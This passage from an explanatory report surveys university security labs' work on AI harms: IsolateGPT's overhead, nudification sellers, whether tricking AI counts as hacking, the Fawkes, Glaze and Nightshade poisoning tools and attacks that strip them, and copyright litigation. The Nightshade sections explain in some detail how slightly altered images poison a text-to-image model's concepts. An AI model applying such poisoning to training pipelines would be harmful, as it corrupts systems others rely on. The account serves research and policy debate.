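| Type of request | Ordinary system | IsolateGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No app | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps working together | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |
| Several apps working separately | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |

IsolateGPT took less than 30 percent longer on about three-quarters of the requests. On a sample of a tenth of them, it cost 1.85 times as much to run. The researchers had not optimised their prototype, and they expect faster and cheaper models to reduce the extra time and cost. Even so, the delay is worst when many apps are involved, as they would be with the kind of all-purpose agent that Roesner described on the panel as the field's "Holy Grail".

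IsolateGPT doesn't stop an attack that stays within one app, such as a malicious email that takes over the email app. It also assumes that the company running the language model is trustworthy, which the plugin study did not. It therefore addresses only part of the threat that the same researchers had described a few months earlier.

### Sexual images made without consent

Roesner's third worry has led to research on people who are harmed by AI without ever using it. "Nudification" software turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image of them without their consent. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, studied the businesses that sell it. Kohno and Brigham were among the eight authors, along with researchers from the University of Florida and Georgetown.

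They examined 20 websites that sell nudification. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a later study of the same problem, describes their work as the first systematic audit of commercial services that handle the whole process for the customer. Earlier research had mostly dealt with face-swapping programs, which took considerable technical skill to use, while these websites require very little.

This is another system that works as designed. The customer pays for a sexual image and the website supplies it, without anyone hacking a system. The software does what its developer and user intend, so it isn't misaligned by the usual definition. The person in the photograph is neither developer nor user. A security researcher can include her in a threat model by listing her among the people to protect and treating the customer and the website as the adversaries.

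An audit of the sellers can't show how many images people make or whom they target, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* examined the images themselves on the forum 4chan. But the audit does draw attention to the businesses, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) extends that focus by mapping the technologies that make such images possible or profitable. These range from training data and models to search engines, app stores and payment processors, which gives regulators more places to intervene than the websites alone.

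For another study, four members of the Washington lab (Wei, Yeung, Roesner and Kohno) interviewed 17 American teachers. Over the previous year, students in at least ten middle and high schools had reportedly made such images of other students. None of the teachers knew of a case at their own school, according to the UW Security Lab, but most expected the problem to grow. They suggested better ways to report it, more teaching about consent and updated school policies, but disagreed about how to punish the students responsible. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common the problem is, but they show that a word like "adversary" is awkward for a student whom the school also has to look after.

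### Power, policing and generative AI

Much of the lab's recent work is about people who have little say over the technology they live with. Kentrell Owens completed his dissertation, *Technology and Power*, in 2025. That year he, Yael Eiger, Kohno, Roesner and a colleague published a study of people's experiences with compulsory immigration surveillance in the US. Eiger has since studied technology in and around American prisons, including surveillance before imprisonment, communication during it and digital scams afterwards. The UW Security Lab describes her subjects as people who "do not choose the technologies" used on them. In August 2026 she gave a talk on "studying up" in security and privacy. Anthropologists use that phrase for research on those who hold power.

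Much of this research isn't about AI, but it helps explain what the lab looks for in AI. A monitoring app that reports a person's location to the authorities may be secure against hackers, but the person carrying the phone may still see the authorities as the threat and can't switch to another product.

Kohno's *Scientific / Technical Articles, Papers, and Reports* lists several 2025 projects that apply a similar concern to generative AI. One examined how gender-biased image generators can affect the unconscious biases of people who see their pictures. Another drew legal and technical lessons about privacy from a large set of training data taken from the web. Tina Yeung's dissertation, defended in June 2026, measured harms in online advertising and generative AI. She was due to join California's privacy regulator.

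The lab still has ties to industry. Its students presented work on security and AI to the computer science school's industry affiliates in 2026, and Kaiming Cheng, who finished his doctorate in 2025, was to join Meta as a research scientist.

### Is tricking a robot hacking?

Some people try to protect themselves from such systems by fooling them, and the law may not distinguish these people from attackers. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) took up this problem after the stop-sign study. Ryan Calo, a law professor at Washington, wrote it with another lawyer, David O'Hair, and three members of the stop-sign team, Ivan Evtimov, Earlence Fernandes and Kohno.

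The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, covers people who enter a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to trick a car's AI never enters the car's computer. On the panel, Calo cited a case in which a gambler found that pressing certain buttons first made an electronic slot machine more likely to pay out. The court decided that this was not hacking, because he had not bypassed any security. But the Act has been used against people who flood a website with traffic until it fails, even though they don't break in either. Calo and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether the Act applied to tricking AI systems.

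They tested it on hypothetical cases. In a passage that Boing Boing's *Danger Will Robinson* (2018) reprinted, a company founder alters a stop sign to mislead a driverless car, and a shoplifter makes up her face so that a grocery store's cameras won't recognise her. The two cases look very similar under the Act because each person deliberately fed a computer false information, even though the shoplifter had a right to make up her own face and the founder had no right to touch the sign.

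If fooling a model counts as hacking, the Act may apply to people who only want to avoid surveillance. Calo gave the example of a traveller who wears make-up to defeat face recognition at an airport. He said she would automatically be guilty of a misdemeanour because the computer belongs to the government. He also feared that if fooling a model never counts as hacking, companies would escape blame for releasing products that are so easy to trick. A carmaker could say that it had kept hackers out of its computers, even if a few stickers could make its cars run a stop sign. Researchers also can't always tell whether testing a system breaks federal law.

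The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first, because a court can decide that the person with the stickers is not a hacker and still hold the carmaker responsible for a fragile product. Calo and colleagues argue that failing to anticipate such tricks is as "unfair" as poor security, and "unfair" is the term the Federal Trade Commission uses when it acts against companies. Calo said on the panel that the commission could use its existing powers this way.

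He proposed revisiting the 1986 Act so that it would explicitly protect research into accountability, safety and bias. He also wanted a formal expectation that AI products resist tricks before they go on sale. Cohn instead wanted to leave tricking outside the Act altogether. "Trick away, my friends," she said, "because that's how we get better stuff." She distrusted exceptions for researchers because American copyright law has had one since 1998 and, by her account, nobody has managed to use it.

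Calo asked Cohn whether she would want to defend someone whose altered stop sign caused a pile-up in San Francisco. She replied that there were other ways to make that illegal than to call it hacking. An advantage of her rule is that a researcher or a traveller in make-up would know in advance that the Act didn't apply, whereas under Calo's they might have to prove that they qualified for protection. But her rule relies on other laws to catch the dangerous cases, and it doesn't by itself make companies build sturdier products. She seemed to recognise this, since she also suggested liability for developers who fail to ask the right questions about security. Another EFF panellist, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, favoured a voluntary promise by AI companies not to pursue people who test their models in good faith.

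A broad reading of the Act could affect the lab's own inventions. In 2021 Evtimov, Kohno and a colleague published FoggySight, a scheme to protect people from face look-up. Under that reading, its users might risk violating the Act, as might someone who alters a stop sign.

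## Why does the Chicago lab treat AI companies as the adversary?

Zhao and Zheng's lab in Chicago built Fawkes, its own tool against unwanted face recognition, a year before FoggySight. The lab then built Glaze and Nightshade for artists. All three tools rely on data poisoning. The owner of the images alters them before posting, so that anyone who trains a model on them without asking gets a model that misbehaves. The adversary is therefore whoever trains the model. For Fawkes that could be a company, a government or a stalker, but by the time of Nightshade the lab was thinking mostly of companies.

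| Tool | Protected person | Adversary | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fawkes (2020) | Anyone who posts photos of themselves | A "tracker" who builds a face-recognition model from scraped photos | Make the model mistake the person for someone else |
| Glaze (2023) | An artist with a recognisable style | Mainly an individual who fine-tunes a model on that artist's work | Make the model learn the wrong style |
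| Nightshade (2024) | Artists and other owners of images, as a group | A company that trains a model on scraped images | Make unlicensed training expensive |

### Fawkes and the trackers

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) gave Clearview AI as its main example of a tracker. The company had collected more than 3 billion online photos and trained a model that could recognise millions of people, without their knowledge or consent. Security researchers normally call someone who tampers with training data the attacker, and the Chicago researchers noted that in their scenario the users were the "attackers" and the trackers were the "targets".

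A face-recognition model contains a feature extractor, which turns a photo into a list of numbers describing the face. Fawkes adds a "cloak" to Alice's photo, a set of changes too small to notice that bring its numbers close to those of a person who looks very different. If a tracker trains a model on her cloaked photos, the model learns the wrong numbers for Alice. When a street camera later captures her real face, the model matches it to somebody else.

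The researchers reported at least 95 percent protection regardless of how the tracker trained the model. They then tested commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, using 50 photos of one co-author for training and 32 for testing. The ordinary cloak fooled Microsoft's service every time, Amazon's 34 percent of the time and Face++ never. A stronger cloak, computed on a feature extractor hardened against small changes, fooled all three every time. This result is striking but comes from a single face. The method also works best if a user controls most of their own photos online, but friends and employers may post others.

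Other researchers soon looked for ways around Fawkes. *Oriole* (2021) warned that Fawkes might not withstand an attacker who knew how it worked. The same year, Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised the more general problem that users have to act first. A tracker can keep the cloaked photos it has downloaded until a better training method is developed, and users can't improve the cloak on those copies.

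### Glaze and the style mimics

The lab moved from faces to art because an artist asked it to. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), the Belgian illustrator Kim Van Deun emailed the lab in 2022 to ask whether Fawkes could protect her pictures. It couldn't, but she told the researchers about an online town hall where artists would discuss generative AI. Zhao joined and heard the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski describe searching for his own name and finding AI-generated copies, "Fake works, signed by my name".

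The choice to fight the models came partly from the artists. At the meeting, Zhao offered several ideas, including a tool to turn scraped art into digital junk and a more cooperative one that would let artists track how much of their work went into a model, and so how much of the profit they might be owed. Karla Ortiz, the artist hosting the meeting, said she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever someone used her name as a prompt.

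For *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,207 people from the art world, nearly all of them artists. Of the artists, 97 percent expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security. More than half of those who posted work online had already removed some of it or begun posting less, or expected to. Many objected less to AI art itself than to scraping without permission or payment, which surprised the researchers. One respondent would have had "no problem" with a system that asked artists and paid them.

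The adversary in the Glaze paper is a "mimic" who wants a model that can paint anything in a particular artist's style. The researchers say the mimic could be an individual or a well-funded company such as Stability AI or OpenAI. A hobbyist could carry out the attack they describe, which needs only a free model, about 20 of the artist's pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The lab's later Nightshade paper describes Glaze as a defence against "home users". In this attack, the AI company's role was to train the model on scraped art and release it.

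Fawkes failed on art because of a difference between the two kinds of model. A face-recognition model mostly keeps information about identity, so a small change can shift its view of a face a long way. An image generator has to keep everything, including objects, positions and colours, and a small change spread over all of that achieves little. Glaze concentrates the change on style by solving

$$\min_{\delta_x}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta_x),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_x|<p$$

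Here x is the original artwork and δₓ is the cloak, the small change that Glaze adds to it. T is a target style unlike the artist's own, such as Cubism for an Impressionist, and Ω(x,T) is the artwork as redrawn in that style by an AI model. Φ is the feature extractor, and Dist measures the distance between two sets of features. |δₓ| measures how visible the cloak is to a person, and p is the maximum Glaze allows, which was 0.05 in the main experiments. The redrawn version shows the same scene as the original, so the cloak brings the two sets of features together mainly by changing the features that represent style.

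To test Glaze, the researchers trained models to mimic 4 living artists and 195 historical ones, and asked artists to judge a sample of the results. The artists rated the protection successful in over 93 percent of cases, compared with less than 5 percent for unprotected work. The figure was still 87 percent when three-quarters of an artist's pictures were unprotected. At the standard strength, 92 percent of the artists would post the protected version of their pictures despite the damage, and almost a third would do so at four times that strength, when anyone could see the marks.

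The researchers also tested Glaze against the training method that Radiya-Dixit's team had devised to defeat face cloaks, and Glaze's success rate stayed above 88 percent. They explained that a slightly weakened face cloak may fail completely because the model only has to pick the right name, whereas any remaining shift in an image generator shows up in the picture. But the artists also counted a mimic's picture as a success for Glaze if it was just bad. This is reasonable if the mimic wants good copies, but it means the figures partly measure picture quality.

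### Nightshade and the companies that scrape

Glaze could do little against the companies that train the original models. When Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) adapted it in *Nightshade* to target those models, they needed about 800 altered pictures to corrupt one concept, which was hardly better than posting pictures with false captions. They wanted something that would damage the model for every user.

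The researchers also wanted to correct an imbalance of power. An artist can add a "do not scrape" notice to a website, but companies can ignore it, and the researchers saw no reliable way to check whether they complied. Larger companies had promised to respect such notices, but smaller ones had no incentive to. In *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (Keegan, 2023), Shawn Shan, the doctoral student who wrote the code for Glaze, said he saw a "huge power asymmetry" between artists and big companies. He hoped the tool would give both sides a reason to work together.

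The Chicago researchers noticed that each concept gets only a small share of a model's training data. In a popular set of 600 million captioned images, the word "dog" went with 0.1 percent and "fantasy" with 0.04 percent. More than 92 percent of the nouns they checked had a share below 0.04 percent. An attacker who wants to spoil only "dog" therefore has to outweigh just the dog pictures, whereas most people had assumed that poisoning a model trained on hundreds of millions of images would take millions of bad ones.

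In their simplest test, the researchers added pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This worked with 500 to 1,000 pictures per concept, but software that compares pictures with their captions caught most of them. For Nightshade, they start with a real photo of a dog and a caption that is clearly about dogs. They have an image generator draw a typical cat, then alter the dog photo very slightly until the model's feature extractor produces nearly the same features for it as for the cat. The altered photo still looks like a dog to a person and still matches its caption.

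These pictures also affect the model more than ordinary ones do. Real dog photos vary in pose, background and caption, so their effects on training partly cancel out. The poisoned photos all push the model towards a standard cat. With 50 of them, the attack worked about 70 to 80 percent of the time, and about 100 were usually enough to make a model draw a cat when asked for a dog. The damage also spread to words such as "puppy" and "husky", so a company couldn't avoid it by rewording the request.

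Adding 100 poisoned images for each of 250 concepts to the training data of Stable Diffusion XL, then a leading open model, made it worse at generating everything, including concepts the attack didn't target. It scored below a 2017 image generator on standard measures of quality.

For three of the four models, the researchers took a finished model and updated it with only 100,000 new images. A concept that made up 0.1 percent of such an update would have about 100 clean pictures, roughly as many as the poisoned ones. The 250 attacks together added 25,000 poisoned pictures to those 100,000. An attacker would need far more poison to do the same damage to a model trained on far more images. For the model the researchers trained from scratch, the poison had to equal about 2 percent of the clean data on a concept. If that held for the set of 600 million, spoiling "dog" would take at least about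 12,000 pictures, which is too many for one artist but feasible for thousands working together. The researchers ran all of these tests on their own copies of models, so the results don't show that Nightshade has damaged a commercial one.

### Making scraping cost more than a licence

Zhao doesn't present Nightshade as a way to destroy image generators. Its goal, he said in Leeson and Ryssdal (2024), in *The “poison pill” that protects artists’ work from AI scraping*, is "to raise the price for unauthorized training on scraped data". The idea amounts to an inequality:

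$$C_{\text{scrape}} + C_{\text{check}} + q\,D \;>\; C_{\text{licence}}$$

The left side is a company's total cost of using images without permission: the cost of collecting them and checking them for poison, plus the expected cost of missing some of it. D is the damage if poison ruins a training run, and q is the probability that it does. The right side is the price of licensing the same number of images. A company that cares only about cost will license the images when the left side is larger.

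Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants 10 million images, which would cost $1 million to license or $100,000 to scrape. Scraping is cheaper until artists start poisoning their images with Nightshade. The company must then spend $50,000 on checking the images, and still faces a 50 percent chance of a ruined training run, which would cost $2 million in repeated training, delay and lost customers. The expected cost of scraping rises to $1.15 million, so the licence is cheaper. If the company then replaces that check with a $100,000 filter that cuts the chance of damage to 10 percent, the expected cost falls to $400,000 and the company goes back to scraping.

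So Nightshade doesn't have to work every time to achieve its aim, as long as the remaining risk is expensive enough. But the value of D is uncertain. The Nightshade paper puts the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion at about $600,000. A large company could afford to lose that much, and a company can also return to an older version of its model. Even if the inequality holds, a company could buy its images from a large picture agency, and the artists who did the poisoning might receive nothing.

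Shan and colleagues tested several filters against Nightshade, and none reduced its success by more than 6 percentage points. They also argue that an effective filter would still give artists what they want, because a company that detects the altered pictures and throws them out isn't training on the artists' work. They call this a "do-not-train" filter. The argument depends on the company discarding the pictures instead of repairing them.

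The lab told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing. According to 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze and Nightshade as Abuse*, only OpenAI replied when a journalist approached the makers of the main image generators. Its spokesperson would not discuss data poisoning directly, but said the company was always trying to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". 80 Level took this as a sign that the tools work, but it's weak evidence, since a company might say the same about an attack that had never harmed it. The word "abuse" does show that OpenAI's threat model treats people who tamper with its models' data as attackers, whereas the lab wants to protect those people from the companies that make the models.

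### Can someone simply remove the protection?

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and two colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind argue that tools like Glaze can't reliably protect artists, and that the "false sense of security" they give may mislead some artists into thinking it is safe to post their work. The two colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had been on Radiya-Dixit's team, and the paper repeats that team's point that people protecting their images have to act first.

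Hönig and colleagues used Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists, five historical and five living, then tried to mimic each artist with methods that needed little skill. The most effective method, Noisy Upscaling, added random noise to the protected picture and then ran a free program that enlarges pictures and cleans up noise, which also removed much of the cloak. The Glaze team had tested a similar method that used image compression instead of noise, and found that the protection held. Hönig and colleagues found that the enlarging program made compression marks worse, which explains why the compression method failed.

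They showed people pairs of imitations, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on unprotected art, and asked which was better. People would choose the imitation based on protected art about half the time if Glaze did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

| How the mimic treated the art protected by Glaze | Share of choices for the imitation of protected art |
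| --- | --- |
| No attempt to remove the cloak | 30% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 40% (median artist) |

Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original results implied a figure of at most 10 percent. The 30 percent is the more damaging result because it came from an ordinary training script not designed to get around Glaze, and artists can't control which script a mimic uses.

The two studies used different judges. The Glaze team recruited artists through professional networks, and some of them may have wanted the tool to succeed. Hönig and colleagues used paid online workers because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to take part in a study that would show the tools' limits. Artists may notice flaws in a copy that customers would miss, and those customers may still buy it, so the online workers are probably better judges of whether artists would lose income.

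The lab responded with Glaze 2.1. Hönig and colleagues, who had already found that version 2.0 didn't stop their methods, say the new version protects against the specific attacks in their paper. But they say it can't help pictures already online, and that somebody may defeat it too. The lab never claimed that Glaze was permanent. In the original paper, Shan and colleagues wrote that they were "under no illusion" that it would remain future-proof, and said they had told users so on their website, on Twitter and by email. They hoped to give artists some protection until laws and regulations caught up.

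Whether imperfect protection is better than none depends on what the artist would otherwise do. An artist who needs to post her work to find customers loses a little time and picture quality by using Glaze, and may stop a lazy mimic. An artist who would have kept her pictures offline can end up worse off if she trusts Glaze and posts them. The lab's own survey suggests many artists are in the second group, since over half of those who posted online were considering posting less. The warnings help only if those artists read and believe them.

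LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, also threatens Nightshade. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it trains a neural network to ignore a picture's content and reconstruct the pattern a protection tool has added. It then flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) explains that LightShed's training data comes from running the protection tools, which are available to anyone, on ordinary pictures and comparing the results with the originals. The 2026 paper's own attack uses ready-made image models, so it doesn't need this data.

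This undermines the "do-not-train" argument. A company that can clean an altered picture has no reason to discard it, so the artist's work ends up in the training data. In the inequality, a cheap and reliable cleaner lowers q and adds little to the cost of checking. Tramèr told Tech Monitor that future filters and new kinds of model would probably absorb Nightshade's poison without ill effects. The lab can keep changing its tools, as it did with Glaze 2.1, but each new version protects only the pictures that artists post afterwards.

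### From software to advocacy

The lab had strong ties to artists from the start. Ortiz gave the researchers her entire catalogue for testing, and is a lead plaintiff in a class action against AI image companies, including Midjourney and Stability AI. Other artists shared the survey, helped design Glaze's interface and made instructional videos. When the researchers presented Glaze at a security conference in 2023, they opened with the career of the painter Kelly McKernan. More than 50 of McKernan's paintings had ended up in a training dataset without consent, credit or payment.

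Both programs are free. By March 2025, people had downloaded Glaze more than 5 million times and Nightshade more than 2 million times, according to Chicago magazine. The lab also offers a web version of Glaze for artists without powerful computers, but it is invitation-only to keep out people who use generative AI in their art, The Chicago Maroon reported. This restriction has more to do with the lab's loyalties than with computer security.

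Security researchers have nevertheless treated Glaze as good work. The Glaze Project, the lab's name for its work on these tools, lists a distinguished paper award and the 2023 Internet Defense Prize from USENIX, which runs the conference where the paper appeared. GARD, the DARPA programme that the stop-sign study inspired, provided part of the funding. But Zhao told Chicago magazine that conversations with other AI researchers at conferences can get awkward, because companies such as Google and Meta pay for much of the research there.

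According to the magazine, he thought AI was mostly a good thing before 2022, and his criticism since then has been mainly of generative AI and the companies that sell it. When the magazine's reporter said "generative AI", Shan corrected her to "exploitive generative AI". He also said that regulators wanted honest advice from people outside the big companies, and that very few technologists had no ties to those companies.

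The lab has tried to provide that advice. By mid-2023 it was working with government representatives and with artists' groups in the United States and Europe. On 25 December 2025 The Glaze Project (2025) announced Zhao's nonprofit, ETCH, giving its full name as "Ethnical Technology and Computing for Humanity", presumably a slip for "Ethical". In another post, Zhao wrote that he had testified as a technical witness, using algorithms, working code and benchmarks to show that data privacy is possible at scale. Lovelace reports in *Meet the computer scientist seeking to save human creativity* that he has also begun work on detecting AI-generated music.

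## What does Ben Zhao say against the AI industry, and how have his claims fared?

Zhao is by far the most outspoken of the professors who lead these groups. He made his broadest criticisms in a January 2025 interview for the podcast Freakonomics Radio. Chicago magazine published more in March 2025, from a conversation in October 2024. His forecasts have fared very differently from his claims about how companies behave.

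| Zhao's claim | How it stood in October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI models have run out of data | Failed, as a reason to expect slower progress |
| The AI bubble is bursting | Failed for 2025; a later crash is still possible |
| Generative models only recombine past work | Hard to defend in mathematics, undecided in art |
| Opt-outs don't work, because nobody can prove what a model trained on | Mostly held |
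| Companies grow first and treat penalties as a cost | Fits one well-documented case |

### Data and the bubble

Many people at the time thought AI developers were running out of data, because language models learn from text and people have written a limited amount of it. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

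Models improved faster after Zhao's interview than before it, as measured by Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. If a shortage had already been holding models back, progress should have slowed. The best score rose by about 17 points in the 21 months before the interview, from about 126 in March 2023 to 142.7 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1). It rose by about 24 points in the next 21 months, to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra).

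Developers had found ways to improve models without more human writing. They gave models problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and reinforced the attempts that worked in training. They also let models spend longer on each answer. OpenAI had already built o1 this way when Zhao spoke. The index can't show whether models also got better at painting or fiction, which have no correct answer to check.

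Zhao also said the bubble was "bursting right now". According to American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026), seven companies closely tied to generative AI accounted for 80 percent of US stock-market growth across much of 2025 and had gained $16 trillion in value over three years. These figures fit either a growing bubble or a healthy boom, but not a bubble that had already begun to burst.

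It remains unclear whether there is a bubble. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since data centres last for years and also serve customers unrelated to OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published audited accounts that show a profit.

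Andy Wu of Harvard Business School thinks the danger depends on how much risk investors and suppliers take on. In Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), he says the companies that run the largest data centres are taking on enormous liabilities, although Big Tech seems well insulated. A crash could therefore hurt lenders and smaller companies much more than Google or Microsoft.

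Zhao went further in Chicago magazine, where he called generative AI "truly the most useless of AI things". "Useless" is too strong, because customers who pay billions of dollars for it presumably find some use for it. In a survey cited by Servaas Storm, an economist who argues that AI is a bubble, about 80 percent of 6,000 firms actively using generative AI in the US, the UK, Australia and Germany reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. This gives Zhao some support, but a tool can help with some tasks without changing a whole firm's figures.

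### Do generative models only recombine past work?

Zhao told Freakonomics Radio that generative models can only recombine what people have already made. He told Chicago magazine that a system like ChatGPT "literally does not know anything". The first claim is difficult to test because nearly all new work reuses something, as when a novelist uses familiar words or a mathematician builds on earlier theorems. If that counts as recombination, people only recombine too. The claim distinguishes models from people only if it means that people can make some kinds of new work that models can't.

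Mathematics is now a poor example of such work. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and even a correct proof may be of little interest. But a checked proof of a new result can't be a copy of an old one, even if each step is familiar.

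Zhao's subject is art, and no software can check whether a painting is original. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative, but the stories resembled one another more than those written without help. This loss of variety is close to what Zhao fears.

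Another experiment is harder for him to explain. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of well-known authors by trained writers and AI models. Expert readers preferred the human versions when the models had only written instructions, but preferred the AI's version after the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works. The improvement came from the author's own books, as Zhao would expect, but the result could compete with a professional's work. This supports his warnings about style mimicry and undermines his view that the technology is useless, since worthless output would take little work from artists.

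Zhao also thinks the industry is damaging its own supply of human art. "AI really depends on the future of human artists," he told Chicago magazine, but it is "destroying the pipeline". If artists give up, future models will have less human work to learn from and more machine-made pictures. He told Lovelace that people might end up consuming "regurgitated content from AI slop" for the rest of their lives.

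Experiments support part of this. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and the later models produced nonsense. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original human data and added machine-made data to it, their models did not collapse. AI companies can keep their archives of human art, so their models need not get worse. But those archives won't supply new styles, and it's too early to know how many young artists will give up before they invent one.

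### Are opt-outs "toothless"?

Under an opt-out, a company may train on anyone's work unless the owner objects. Zhao calls such schemes "toothless" because artists can't prove that a company ignored their objection. An opt-out can also fail earlier, if artists have no way to object or if crawlers, the programs that gather web pages for AI companies, collect their work anyway.

Zhao and Shan studied these earlier problems with researchers at the University of California San Diego, surveying 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Nearly all wanted a way to keep AI crawlers out, but most had never heard of robots.txt, the file that holds a website's "do not scrape" notice. Knowing about it would not have helped many of them, since more than three-quarters of the artists' websites in the study ran on hosting services that didn't let the owner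 edit the file.

The researchers also found that most crawlers run by large AI companies obeyed robots.txt, with ByteDance's Bytespider the clear exception. This is better behaviour than "toothless" suggests. Services such as Cloudflare, which sit between a website and its visitors, can also block crawlers before they reach the site. The researchers found that this protected sites better than robots.txt, though few sites used it at the time. Neither method helps with copies on other people's websites, or with pictures that companies collected years ago.

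Suppose a company did ignore an artist's objection. To prove it from the outside, she would need membership inference, a way of working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. The simplest version relies on the fact that models usually do slightly better on material they have seen before. It labels a work x as training data if

$$\ell(f,x)<\tau$$

Here f is the model, τ is a cut-off chosen by the tester, and ℓ is the model's error on the work, such as how badly it predicts the next words of a story. But a low error can have other causes. A model can easily predict a story full of clichés even if it has never seen it.

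False alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the false alarm rate is low. If a model trained on 100 of 10,000 pictures (these numbers are invented), a test that catches 60 of those 100 but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would produce 495 false alarms. Only 60 of the 555 flagged pictures, or 11 percent, would have been in the training data.

Actual tests on language models often do worse. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that existing methods barely beat guessing in most settings. Developers use enormous collections of text and usually train these models on each passage only a few times, so a single work leaves little trace. Many passages also closely resemble others in the collection, which makes it harder to tell whether a particular one was included.

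In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic problem. To rely on such a test in court, an artist would need to know how often it wrongly indicates that a model was trained on their work. Measuring this would require running the test on a model trained on the same data without the disputed work, and only the company could produce that model. Co-author Florian Tramèr was one of the researchers who broke Glaze, but on this point his findings support Zhao.

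They do accept some kinds of proof. An author could generate 1,000 random strings of text, hide one on her website and keep the other 999 secret. If a model later assigns the published string a higher probability than all the others, the chance of this happening without the model having trained on it is 1 in 1,000. They also accept a long passage that a model recites word for word. But the first method works only if the author hides the string before a crawler copies her site and can later see the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal.

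Opt-outs have more legal force in the European Union, where a 2019 directive requires commercial users to respect them. The EU's later AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. But an illustrator can't learn from a summary whether the training data included one of her pictures, so Zhao's claim about proof still mostly holds for individual artists with no access to a company's records.

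### What *Bartz v. Anthropic* proved

A lawsuit can force a company to open its records. In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes Claude, on behalf of themselves and others in the same position. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate libraries, according to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

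Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but preferred to steal them, to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became less keen on training on pirated books "for legal reasons" but kept them. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had handled partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent "an email or two" to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

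On 23 June 2025, Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, meaning copying that American law allows without permission. He ruled that scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

The writers therefore won on how Anthropic obtained the books but lost on whether it could train on them without asking, the question closest to Zhao's campaign. The ruling also weakens opt-outs in the US, because a company that may train on a work without permission has less reason to respect a refusal. Other judges may disagree with Alsup. Two days later, Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that such training would often be illegal because it could flood the market with competing works.

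In July 2025, Alsup allowed the writers to sue on behalf of everyone who held the rights to properly registered books from two of the pirate libraries. This was the first such decision among the class actions against AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Authors’ Copyright Class Action Certified Against Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic had objected that identifying the books and their owners would be a nightmare. Alsup replied in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) that Anthropic had identified its own books with catalogue numbers and hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file or text, and identical copies give the same code.

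Zhao helped make this case. His LightBox Expo speaker biography, *Ben Y. Zhao*, describes him as a key technical expert in several class actions, including this one. Alsup's orders cite an "Expert Zhao" on the number of copies Anthropic downloaded, which of the writers' books came from which library, how software can match files by their hashes, and how books passed from the library into training. Alsup could rely on this evidence about files and methods without sharing Zhao's opinion of the industry.

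The orders support another of Zhao's points by showing that at least one leading developer depended on skilled human authors, even after models had begun to improve in other ways. When Anthropic stopped training on pirated books, its models took a "performance hit", and the company looked for books of equal quality. It particularly valued good writing.

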